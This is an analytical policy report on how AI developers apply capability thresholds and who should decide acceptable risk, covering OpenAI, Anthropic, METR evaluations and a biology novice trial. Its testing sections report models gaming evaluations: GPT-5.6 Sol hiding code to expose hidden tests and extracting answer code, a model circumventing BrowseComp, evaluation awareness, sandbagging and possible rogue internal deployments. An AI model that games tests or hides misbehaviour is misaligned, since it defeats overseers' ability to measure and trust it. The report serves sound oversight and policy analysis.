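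These three descriptions of Astra require different amounts of evidence. If OpenAI's specialists had seen a 20% chance that Astra had the ability, they could honestly have written that they could not rule it out, but not that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI acted on the weaker finding and announced it, which was the cautious choice. Its framework does not specify how likely a crossing must be before the company acts, so less cautious leaders could have waited for more evidence.

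The Critical finding also did not prevent the release. OpenAI gave customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers. The framework required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not quantify that standard. The same leadership decided both that the model was at the highest danger level and that it was safe enough to release.

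OpenAI was also rewriting its framework while applying it to Astra. The company had never had a model at the Critical level before, so it had some reason to revise rules that nobody had used. A government inspector could not usually rewrite a rule halfway through an inspection.

### Anthropic's decision on Opus 5.5

In September 2026, Anthropic found that its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reached the CB-1 threshold but not the much higher CB-2 threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it gives a person with, for example, an undergraduate science degree significant help with a known kind of weapon.

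The CB-2 threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. To reach it, a model must enable the team to design, test and spread a new agent without recruiting a specialist it would otherwise have needed, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. The resulting event must also be potentially at least as bad as COVID-19. A model could therefore make a skilled team much faster and remain below CB-2 if the team still needed a leading specialist for one essential step.

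Anthropic had already made a judgment of this kind in June. It wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the model's abilities and tests, that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it still placed Mythos 5 below CB-2.

On 26 May 2026, two weeks before that card appeared, Anthropic revised the threshold's definition of novel weapons production "to better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, its threshold for more advanced weapons work had been based on whether a model could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programmes. The current test is based on whether a model can replace scarce experts. Significant help to well-funded teams sounds closer to the 2025 test, though Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed that threshold, since a well-funded team is not the same as a state programme.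 The new definition may also be better, because it focuses on the step that stops most attackers today. But Anthropic did not need any outsider's agreement to change the definition or to apply it.

### A threshold based on the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is harder to apply because it depends mainly on how fast AI is improving. In the company's example, computing power and better methods together multiply a model's effective scale by nine each year. The pace of progress doubles when two years' growth at that rate, a factor of 81 (9 × 9), happens in one year. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a large part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to speed up further.

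In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". It introduced a new definition that month, and clarified in April that the definition referred to the speed of AI progress rather than the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

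Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. This gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in measuring AI progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but still thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

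Outsiders could not check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster too, which would add to the danger. His argument is reasonable, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, as he acknowledged.

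In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It changed its position the next day in a filing for its planned public share sale. Zinner reports that the company had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

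The two statements are compatible, because the policy allows Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed when it observes or expects a doubling. Expectations are useful because a faster trend shows up in test results only after the research behind it has finished. However, Anthropic did not publish its forecasts, so outsiders could not judge whether the decision came too early or too late.

It is also unclear which duties follow. Several of the policy's stronger commitments apply to "highly capable" models, defined as models that cross this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no current model has, Anthropic could argue that those commitments have not yet taken effect. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures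 could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy allows Anthropic to pause whenever it sees fit.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic argued that a company that stops alone may leave AI development to others with weaker protections and lose its own ability to do safety research, which could increase the total risk.

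Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on other companies. It will delay development if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse. If a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, neither commitment requires a delay. Version 3.0 also introduced the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than "hard commitments".

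In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic for announcing the change openly, but argued that people had relied on the earlier promises and that breaking them would make later promises harder to believe. In a companion post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite at Anthropic, thought specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred aspirational goals.

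Even if Anthropic's reasoning about competition is correct, the change weakens the policy as a threshold. An outsider could previously ask whether the safeguards were adequate, but would now also need to know how far ahead Anthropic was and how good its competitors' safeguards were. Anthropic admits that it often will not have enough information about that itself.

Anthropic had already made its policy less specific in October 2024. The original version named tests in advance and required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in computing power. Anthropic replaced these with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, because the best tests changed often and nobody could calculate the right margin with confidence. At the same time, it disclosed several small breaches of the old rules, including a set of tests finished three days late. It also extended the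 interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work.

Breaching this policy would not necessarily break California law. Anthropic uses its own definition of "catastrophic risk" and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so the promises the attorney general can enforce may differ from those in the policy.

### How the frameworks scored

In a wider comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and who is responsible. The researchers published a score, supporting quotations and their reasons for each company on each criterion.

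Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could make their frameworks much stronger by adopting one another's practices. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest in governance, at 20 per cent compared with 75 per cent.

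No company scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic was the only one to describe a senior risk officer in detail, so its second signature is unusual in the industry, even if it has limits.

The percentages measure the companies' written commitments, not their safety. A company with good practices would score badly if its document was short, and a detailed document would score well even if the company ignored it. The researchers checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgment. One of the researchers had led the work on the model framework behind the criteria, and some developers might reject that framework as a standard. The results are more useful for finding gaps that almost every company shares. They predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy,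 so the 34 per cent is for an older version.

### The case for letting developers decide

Developers have evidence that others lack. Anthropic shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, while METR needed special permission and could not publish much of what it saw. Developers also employ many of the people who understand the models best. Anthropic describes its outside reviews as an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for such work. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra within days of the tests, and an agency would probably have needed longer to obtain the results and agree on what they meant.

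These are good reasons to have developers run the tests and warn of danger, but not to let them decide how much harm is acceptable. Speed matters most when a developer needs to stop, and it can always do that without permission. Waiting for an outside decision would delay a developer mainly when it wanted to go ahead.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models. If either company finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it may have to delay a product or spend money on safeguards, and it may lose ground to a competitor. Both companies still announced unwelcome findings in 2026, so the conflict does not always decide the outcome. The conflict may have more influence on choices that attract less attention, such as how to define "significant" or when to revise a definition.

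Anthropic recognises the risk of conflicts of interest when it chooses outside reviewers. They must not have a financial interest in the company, and their success should not depend entirely on keeping it as a client. Amodei, a co-founder, could not meet that standard, yet he is one of the two people who make the final decision. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments "are adequate".

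### A common minimum for all companies

Anterola and colleagues proposed a more limited change in July 2026. Each company would keep its own framework, but all of them would accept a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. The researchers hoped this would reduce the pressure to match the competitor with the loosest rules.

For cyberattacks, they would base the minimum on the harm that a model adds in a year. They divide attacks into types and estimate the harm from each type with the formula

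expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers calculate the expected harm with and without the model and take the difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 per cent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the expected harm becomes $225 million, so the model adds $125 million. The researchers then adjust the result for how the company releases the model. If restricting it to vetted users removed four-fifths of the added harm, $25 million would remain. Publishing the model for anyone to download could raise the added harm above $125 million, because users could remove its safeguards.

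An attacker must usually complete several steps in a row, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps and a 50 per cent chance at each, about 3 per cent of attempts succeed. If a model raises each chance to 60 per cent, almost 8 per cent succeed. A small improvement at every step can therefore more than double the number of successful attacks, which a company might overlook if it tested each step separately.

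This method would make companies state assumptions that their present thresholds leave out. An auditor could dispute a specific success rate more easily than the word "meaningful". But the result depends on uncertain estimates. The researchers start from about $500 billion a year in global harm from cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their other inputs as illustrative. A company could pass by choosing favourable values within those ranges. Somebody would still have to decide how much added harm is too much, and no existing body could enforce that decision on every developer.

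For AI research, the researchers proposed a minimum based on the observed rate of progress and found it compatible with all three companies' wording. They could not produce a defensible number for biological weapons because there was too little public evidence about how much a model's help changes an attacker's chance of success.

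## How much can tests tell the person who signs?

A person who certifies that a model is below a threshold usually relies on test scores and a description of how the testers ran the model, and in rare cases also on a trial with human volunteers. This evidence can show much more easily that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability with one convincing demonstration. If the model breaks into a well-defended test network without human help, it has the ability, even if its previous ten attempts failed. Ruling the capability out is harder, because testers must show that nobody could get the model to do it by any realistic method. When a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Developers mostly want certificates that rule a capability out, because a model below the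 threshold needs fewer safeguards.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers give a model 20 attempts at a difficult break-in and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is about 5 per cent when p is 14 per cent. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 14 per cent, but they cannot rule out a rate of 10 per cent.

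For n attempts, the upper limit is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is larger than a few dozen, p is close to 3/n. So 300 failures in a row exclude success rates above about 1 per cent, and excluding rates above 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000.

A model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts can still be dangerous, because an attacker who runs it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Software can repeat many cyberattacks quickly, but one attempt in a biology laboratory can take weeks. A test in which the model never succeeds is therefore less reassuring for cyberattacks than for biology.

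The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what an attacker would do. If all 300 attempts use the same flawed instructions, they may all fail for the same reason, and the testers will have learned little more than from the first attempt.

### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Testers can improve its instructions, give it tools or more computing time, train it further, or switch off its refusals. Ziosi and colleagues note that the capabilities of frontier systems depend on context, prompting and the tools connected to them. Too little elicitation produces a low score that can be mistaken for evidence of safety, and a developer that wants a low score can get one without falsifying anything by stopping early. A signer should therefore ask how long the testers worked and whether they had a version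 of the model without refusals.

A test can also be too easy. When the best models solve nearly every task, the test is saturated and no longer shows how far their ability extends beyond the hardest task. METR's software tasks have this problem. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but estimates for the strongest models still depend on those few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

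### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, such awareness can skew test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or behave badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research test. The model inferred which test it was taking and used the reasoning ability that BrowseComp measures to get around the test.

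Evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. Where the models' written reasoning was visible, it showed signs of evaluation awareness in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those with continuous robot control. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes with such signs and 39 per cent of its other episodes. But the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, a model went ahead with a pour after writing that the correct behaviour might be to refuse but that "the eval probably wants the pour done".

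Evaluators also cannot rely on written reasoning alone, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely in tests, even when their reasoning does not mention a test.

Most of these studies concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability threshold depends on what it can do. The same problem affects capability tests if a model deliberately underperforms. METR (2026) warns that capable models may lower their performance, and has improved its automated monitors to detect this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document about an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgment of whether a model pursues the goals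 its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates how long an expert takes on each task, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, as described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

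Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, at least as far as METR could detect. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
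|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a drawback. Counting them as failures could understate Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. The resulting estimates differ greatly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

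Suppose a law set a threshold at, say, 40 hours. Sol would be below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two, so whoever chose the scoring rule would decide the result.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable expert judgment, but OpenAI supplied the scores, and a trend is a poor way to detect a model that departs from it.

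An honest certificate could state the three estimates, the high rate of cheating, and METR's opinion that Sol was below the Critical level, along with its reasons. It could not state that Sol had a time horizon of 11 hours or that the time horizon test had ruled out the Critical level. It also could not cover biological weapons, because METR did not test for them in this evaluation.

OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave less, because they might have learned to hide it. A report that found no misbehaviour in a later model could therefore mean that the model was better behaved or that it was better at evading detection. METR wrote that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal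 systems to tell which.

Even a robust time horizon would describe performance only on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is a much shorter horizon than even the lowest estimate for Sol. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks tend to use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. If he is right, a high score is weak evidence that a model can do the real work. A low score is stronger evidence that it can't, provided the elicitation was good, because a model that fails the tidy version of a task will probably fail the messy one too.

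### A trial with 153 novices

Making a biological weapon takes physical skill, which is part of the gap between a test and the real thing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

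The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

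The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

The trial was too small to establish that the models did not help. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that cut novices' success by three-quarters and with models that multiplied it by 2.6. If 6.6 per cent is the right figure for the internet alone, the upper end would mean a success rate of about 17 per cent with a model.

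The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggested a modest benefit. Of the people with AI models, 68.8 per cent grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

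The trial also illustrates the problem of elicitation. Forty per cent of the people with AI models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and many novices would not have recognised the errors. Someone with a year's practice using these models might have got more out of them, although the trial's heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells.

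A certifier could honestly state, based on this trial, that novices who used these models in mid-2025 did not complete the sequence significantly more often than novices with the internet alone, and that the trial could not exclude a 2.6-fold increase. The trial does not support a claim that the models gave no meaningful help. Even if the true figure were exactly 1.4, someone would have to decide whether that was "meaningful", the word OpenAI uses in its threshold.

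The certificate also could not cover a complete attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and tested each step separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the steps, but could also ask a model for help with this.

The certificate also could not cover later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had crossed the company's lower biological threshold. That model is much newer than those tested in the trial, so the trial neither supports nor contradicts the finding.

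### Who gets to see what

A developer can examine everything it has, including unreleased models, training methods and records of how its staff use its systems, while outside evaluators see what the developer allows. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, let it read the model's unedited reasoning, and answered a questionnaire. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but wrote that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

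Anthropic allowed a closer look later in the year. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company assessing how much AI was speeding up its research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that they saw internal test scores and data on computing power, and conducted about 15 staff interviews that excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic redacted much of the published version of the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material.

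Access to unreleased models can change what evaluators find. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing. Evaluators who tested only released products could not have examined that risk inside the companies.

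Government institutes may have expertise that private evaluators lack, including classified knowledge of weapons, but that expertise does not give them a right to see a model. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Commission has a stronger position because of its powers under the AI Act.

Mother Jones contrasts METR's arrangements, which depend on company policy, with the stricter independence of bank examiners. Brundage and colleagues would give auditors secure access to a model's internal workings, training processes and governance records, with more access when they are meant to provide more assurance. Access to internal workings could also help evaluators assess models that recognise when they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers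 trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved as it would with real users. An evaluator with only remote access to a model could not use this method.

### How long a finding lasts

A certificate describes a model as the testers found it. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of data, which can add abilities or weaken refusals. If the developer lets anyone download the model, strangers can fine-tune it too, so a signer would have to anticipate versions that do not exist yet.

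New tools can make a finding outdated even if the model stays the same. In the laboratory trial, the models' wrong DNA sequences held novices back. Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make significantly fewer errors of this kind. A finding that novices failed at that step in 2025 might not hold for novices who can connect a general model to such a system.

Repeating every test after every small change would be slow and expensive, so evaluators sometimes extend an earlier finding. METR had found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain risks. It applied that finding to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it judged the new model to be such an improvement, with no important changes to its design, training incentives or available tools. An outsider who extends a finding this way depends heavily on the developer to disclose such changes.

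Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when any of them fails. For Sol, these assumptions could include the model version, the tools METR gave it and the absence of further training. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Sol by late November. A customer could not use the June evaluation as evidence about the new model.

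### Why imperfect tests are still useful

Developers can add safeguards without proof that a model is dangerous. They can treat a threshold as crossed whenever they cannot rule that out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August 2026. Imperfect tests can support that decision because it requires only reasonable doubt about the model's safety.

The two possible mistakes often have very different costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 billion and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost $50 billion. The safeguards would then be worth having if the chance that the model had crossed the threshold was more than about 2 per cent. A test that left a 10 per cent chance would therefore justify the safeguards, even though it would be useless for certifying the model as safe.

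A precautionary rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests. It keeps safeguards in place until someone provides good evidence of safety, so a developer needs strong elicitation to show that its model can do without them. If safeguards applied only after someone proved danger, the developer would benefit from weak elicitation.

No number of tests can rule out every possible success. Applied literally, the precautionary rule would put every capable model permanently above the threshold, and developers would probably start to ignore it. A workable rule has to state how much evidence is enough. It could require, for example, 300 failed attempts by a skilled team using a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and new tests whenever the model or its tools changed significantly. A tester could honestly certify that a model had met this requirement. But 300 failures are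 still consistent with a success rate of almost 1 per cent, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

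## Who should decide how much risk is too much?

The candidates for deciding how much risk from AI models the public should bear are developers, legislatures, an expert agency, standards bodies, competing private verifiers, and the public, through consultations or citizens' panels. The table compares them on five qualities. The ratings are rough, and a well-designed institution could do better than some of its ratings.

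| | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Speed | Answerability for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Best on models, poor on attackers | Low, since a finding of danger costs them money | Low | Days | Lawsuits and lost customers |
| **Legislatures** | Limited | Mixed, because companies lobby them | Highest | Years | Elections |
| **Expert agency** | Limited at first, but can grow | Mixed, because of industry and political pressure | High if a statute defines its task | Weeks or months | Courts and legislative oversight |
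| **Standards bodies** | Good on technical matters | Depends on who sits on the committees | Low on questions of values | Often slow | Very little |
| **Private verifiers** | Good if they have access | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Low | Days or weeks | Loss of clients or of a licence |
| **Public deliberation** | Limited on technology | High | High if participants are representative | Months | None |

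Developers have only part of the information needed to estimate how much harm their models could cause. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence on who wants to cause harm and where society is vulnerable. A developer could measure exactly how much its model helps a novice cause harm and still have little idea how many deaths would follow.

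A legislature has the best claim to set a limit on harm, because voters can remove its members. But legislatures work slowly: fifteen months passed between the veto of SB 1047 and SB 53 taking effect. A legislature's authority also ends at its borders, and cyberattacks and epidemics can cross them. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may have to count harm anywhere in the world, but none of the six candidates is accountable to everyone at risk.

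Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, can have more influence than their voluntary status suggests. EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard from an officially appointed body. If such a standard included a limit on acceptable harm, a technical committee would in effect have made a political decision.

Public opinion is easier to measure than to turn into a threshold. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 per cent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 per cent were optimistic or excited.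 Knowing that someone wants a pause doesn't tell us whether they would accept a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack in return for better medicines. A citizens' panel could discuss that trade-off with experts over several weekends, though Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or underused.

### The argument for regulators

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Regulators have better incentives than companies when much of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer earns the revenue from its model, but most victims of a biological attack would not be its customers.

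Under the proposal, someone sets a limit on harm, called the risk threshold. Analysts work out which model abilities would lead to harm above that limit, and these become the capability thresholds that developers test their models against. Developers then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because tests of ability are much less uncertain than estimates of harm. Regulators would not have to apply the risk threshold to every daily decision.

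Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator allows a model to add at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that 50 people a year make a serious attempt, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The model reaches the limit if it adds two in a million to each person's chance:

50 × 2/1,000,000 = 1/10,000

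That would triple each attacker's chance of success, so the capability threshold should be below a threefold increase. If the intelligence services believe that 200 people a year are attempting attacks, the same limit allows only a 1.5-fold increase.

In the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, the researchers could not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success at the central tasks. Even if success at those tasks perfectly predicted success in real attacks, the trial could show that the models are below the first capability threshold but not the second. The difference comes entirely from the number of attackers, which the developer does not know.

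Setting the limit in advance also helps because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong reason to decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. A limit in common units, such as expected deaths, lets developers compare biological risks with cyber risks, so that they do not guard heavily against one risk while neglecting a larger one.

However, a company that cannot change the limit may be tempted to lower its estimate of the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to divide the work among several assessors. One assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning a biological attack, another how much it helps with acquiring the pathogen, and others how much it helps with later steps. Each would then find it harder to bias the overall estimate.

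The estimates are also unreliable, because there have been few serious AI incidents and analysts must depend on risk models and expert opinion. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to exceed the risk limit if the capability has large benefits, or if there is good reason to distrust the estimate.

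This flexibility could defeat the purpose of having a regulator set the limit. Almost any estimate of AI risk is open to doubt, so a developer that wanted to release a model could usually find a reason to override the limit. The proposal works better if the regulator makes the exceptions. Koessler and colleagues include a version of this: a company that exceeds a risk threshold must notify the regulator, which may have the power to veto the decision.

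### Principles first, rules later

A regulator also has to decide how specific its requirements should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of regulating drivers. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. Police can check the rule with a camera, but 70 may be too fast in fog. The principle requires drivers to slow down in fog, but they and the police may disagree about what speed is reasonable.

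Companies can also game a specific rule, and AI developers might do the same with a fixed test. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars produced low emissions in official tests and much higher emissions on the road.

They recommend that governments start by relying mostly on principles for frontier AI, have regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply them, and quickly build up the regulators' expertise. As understanding improves, more of the principles should become rules. This advice assumes, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

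The last assumption is plausible if a developer has to explain its reasoning. An official who cannot design a biology test may still notice that the developer tested only a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions. But the official needs access to the evidence and enough training to see what is missing. Schuett and colleagues themselves say that regulators have limited expertise and information.

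They also recommend either specific rules or considerable oversight when companies' interests differ greatly from the public's, which they assume is true of AI developers. California and New York have adopted open standards but do not require an official to judge whether a developer's thresholds are adequate, so they lack the oversight on which the case for principles depends. The EU is closer to the recommendation because the European Commission can challenge a developer's judgment.

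A numerical risk threshold has some advantages of both approaches. It specifies the result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. If a new filter cuts the risk more cheaply than an old one, the developer can switch without waiting for a change in the law.

Bommasani and colleagues reached a similar position in the report of Newsom's Working Group, under the motto "trust but verify". They want policymakers to set clear standards for what companies disclose, and they want independent checks on companies' safety claims. They also recommend reporting harmful incidents after release, which would supply some of the missing data on risk. The group took no position on any particular bill.

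The report's advice on thresholds is mainly about which companies and models a policy should cover. It recommends that policymakers decide what result they want before choosing a threshold, which is good advice for dangerous capabilities too. But none of its eight principles covers who should decide how much harm is acceptable.

### The case against government limits

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball argues against an AI licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, doubts that one agency could understand the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology. He also expects it to come under pressure from both the AI industry and groups opposed to AI, and thinks it would concentrate too much power in one place. He also rejects a hands-off approach,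 and would have private organisations do much of the work of verifying safety claims.

The range of risks is a serious problem for an agency that regulates every use of AI, but less so for one that deals only with a few kinds of catastrophe. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that regulators could eventually decide whether to approve the largest training runs and the release of high-risk models. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, as operators of nuclear plants do. He expects this to involve five to ten of the largest companies, each training such a model once or twice a year. An agency could manage 20 decisions a year, but Belfield accepts that his approach would be much less attractive if cheaper training methods allowed many more companies to build dangerous models.

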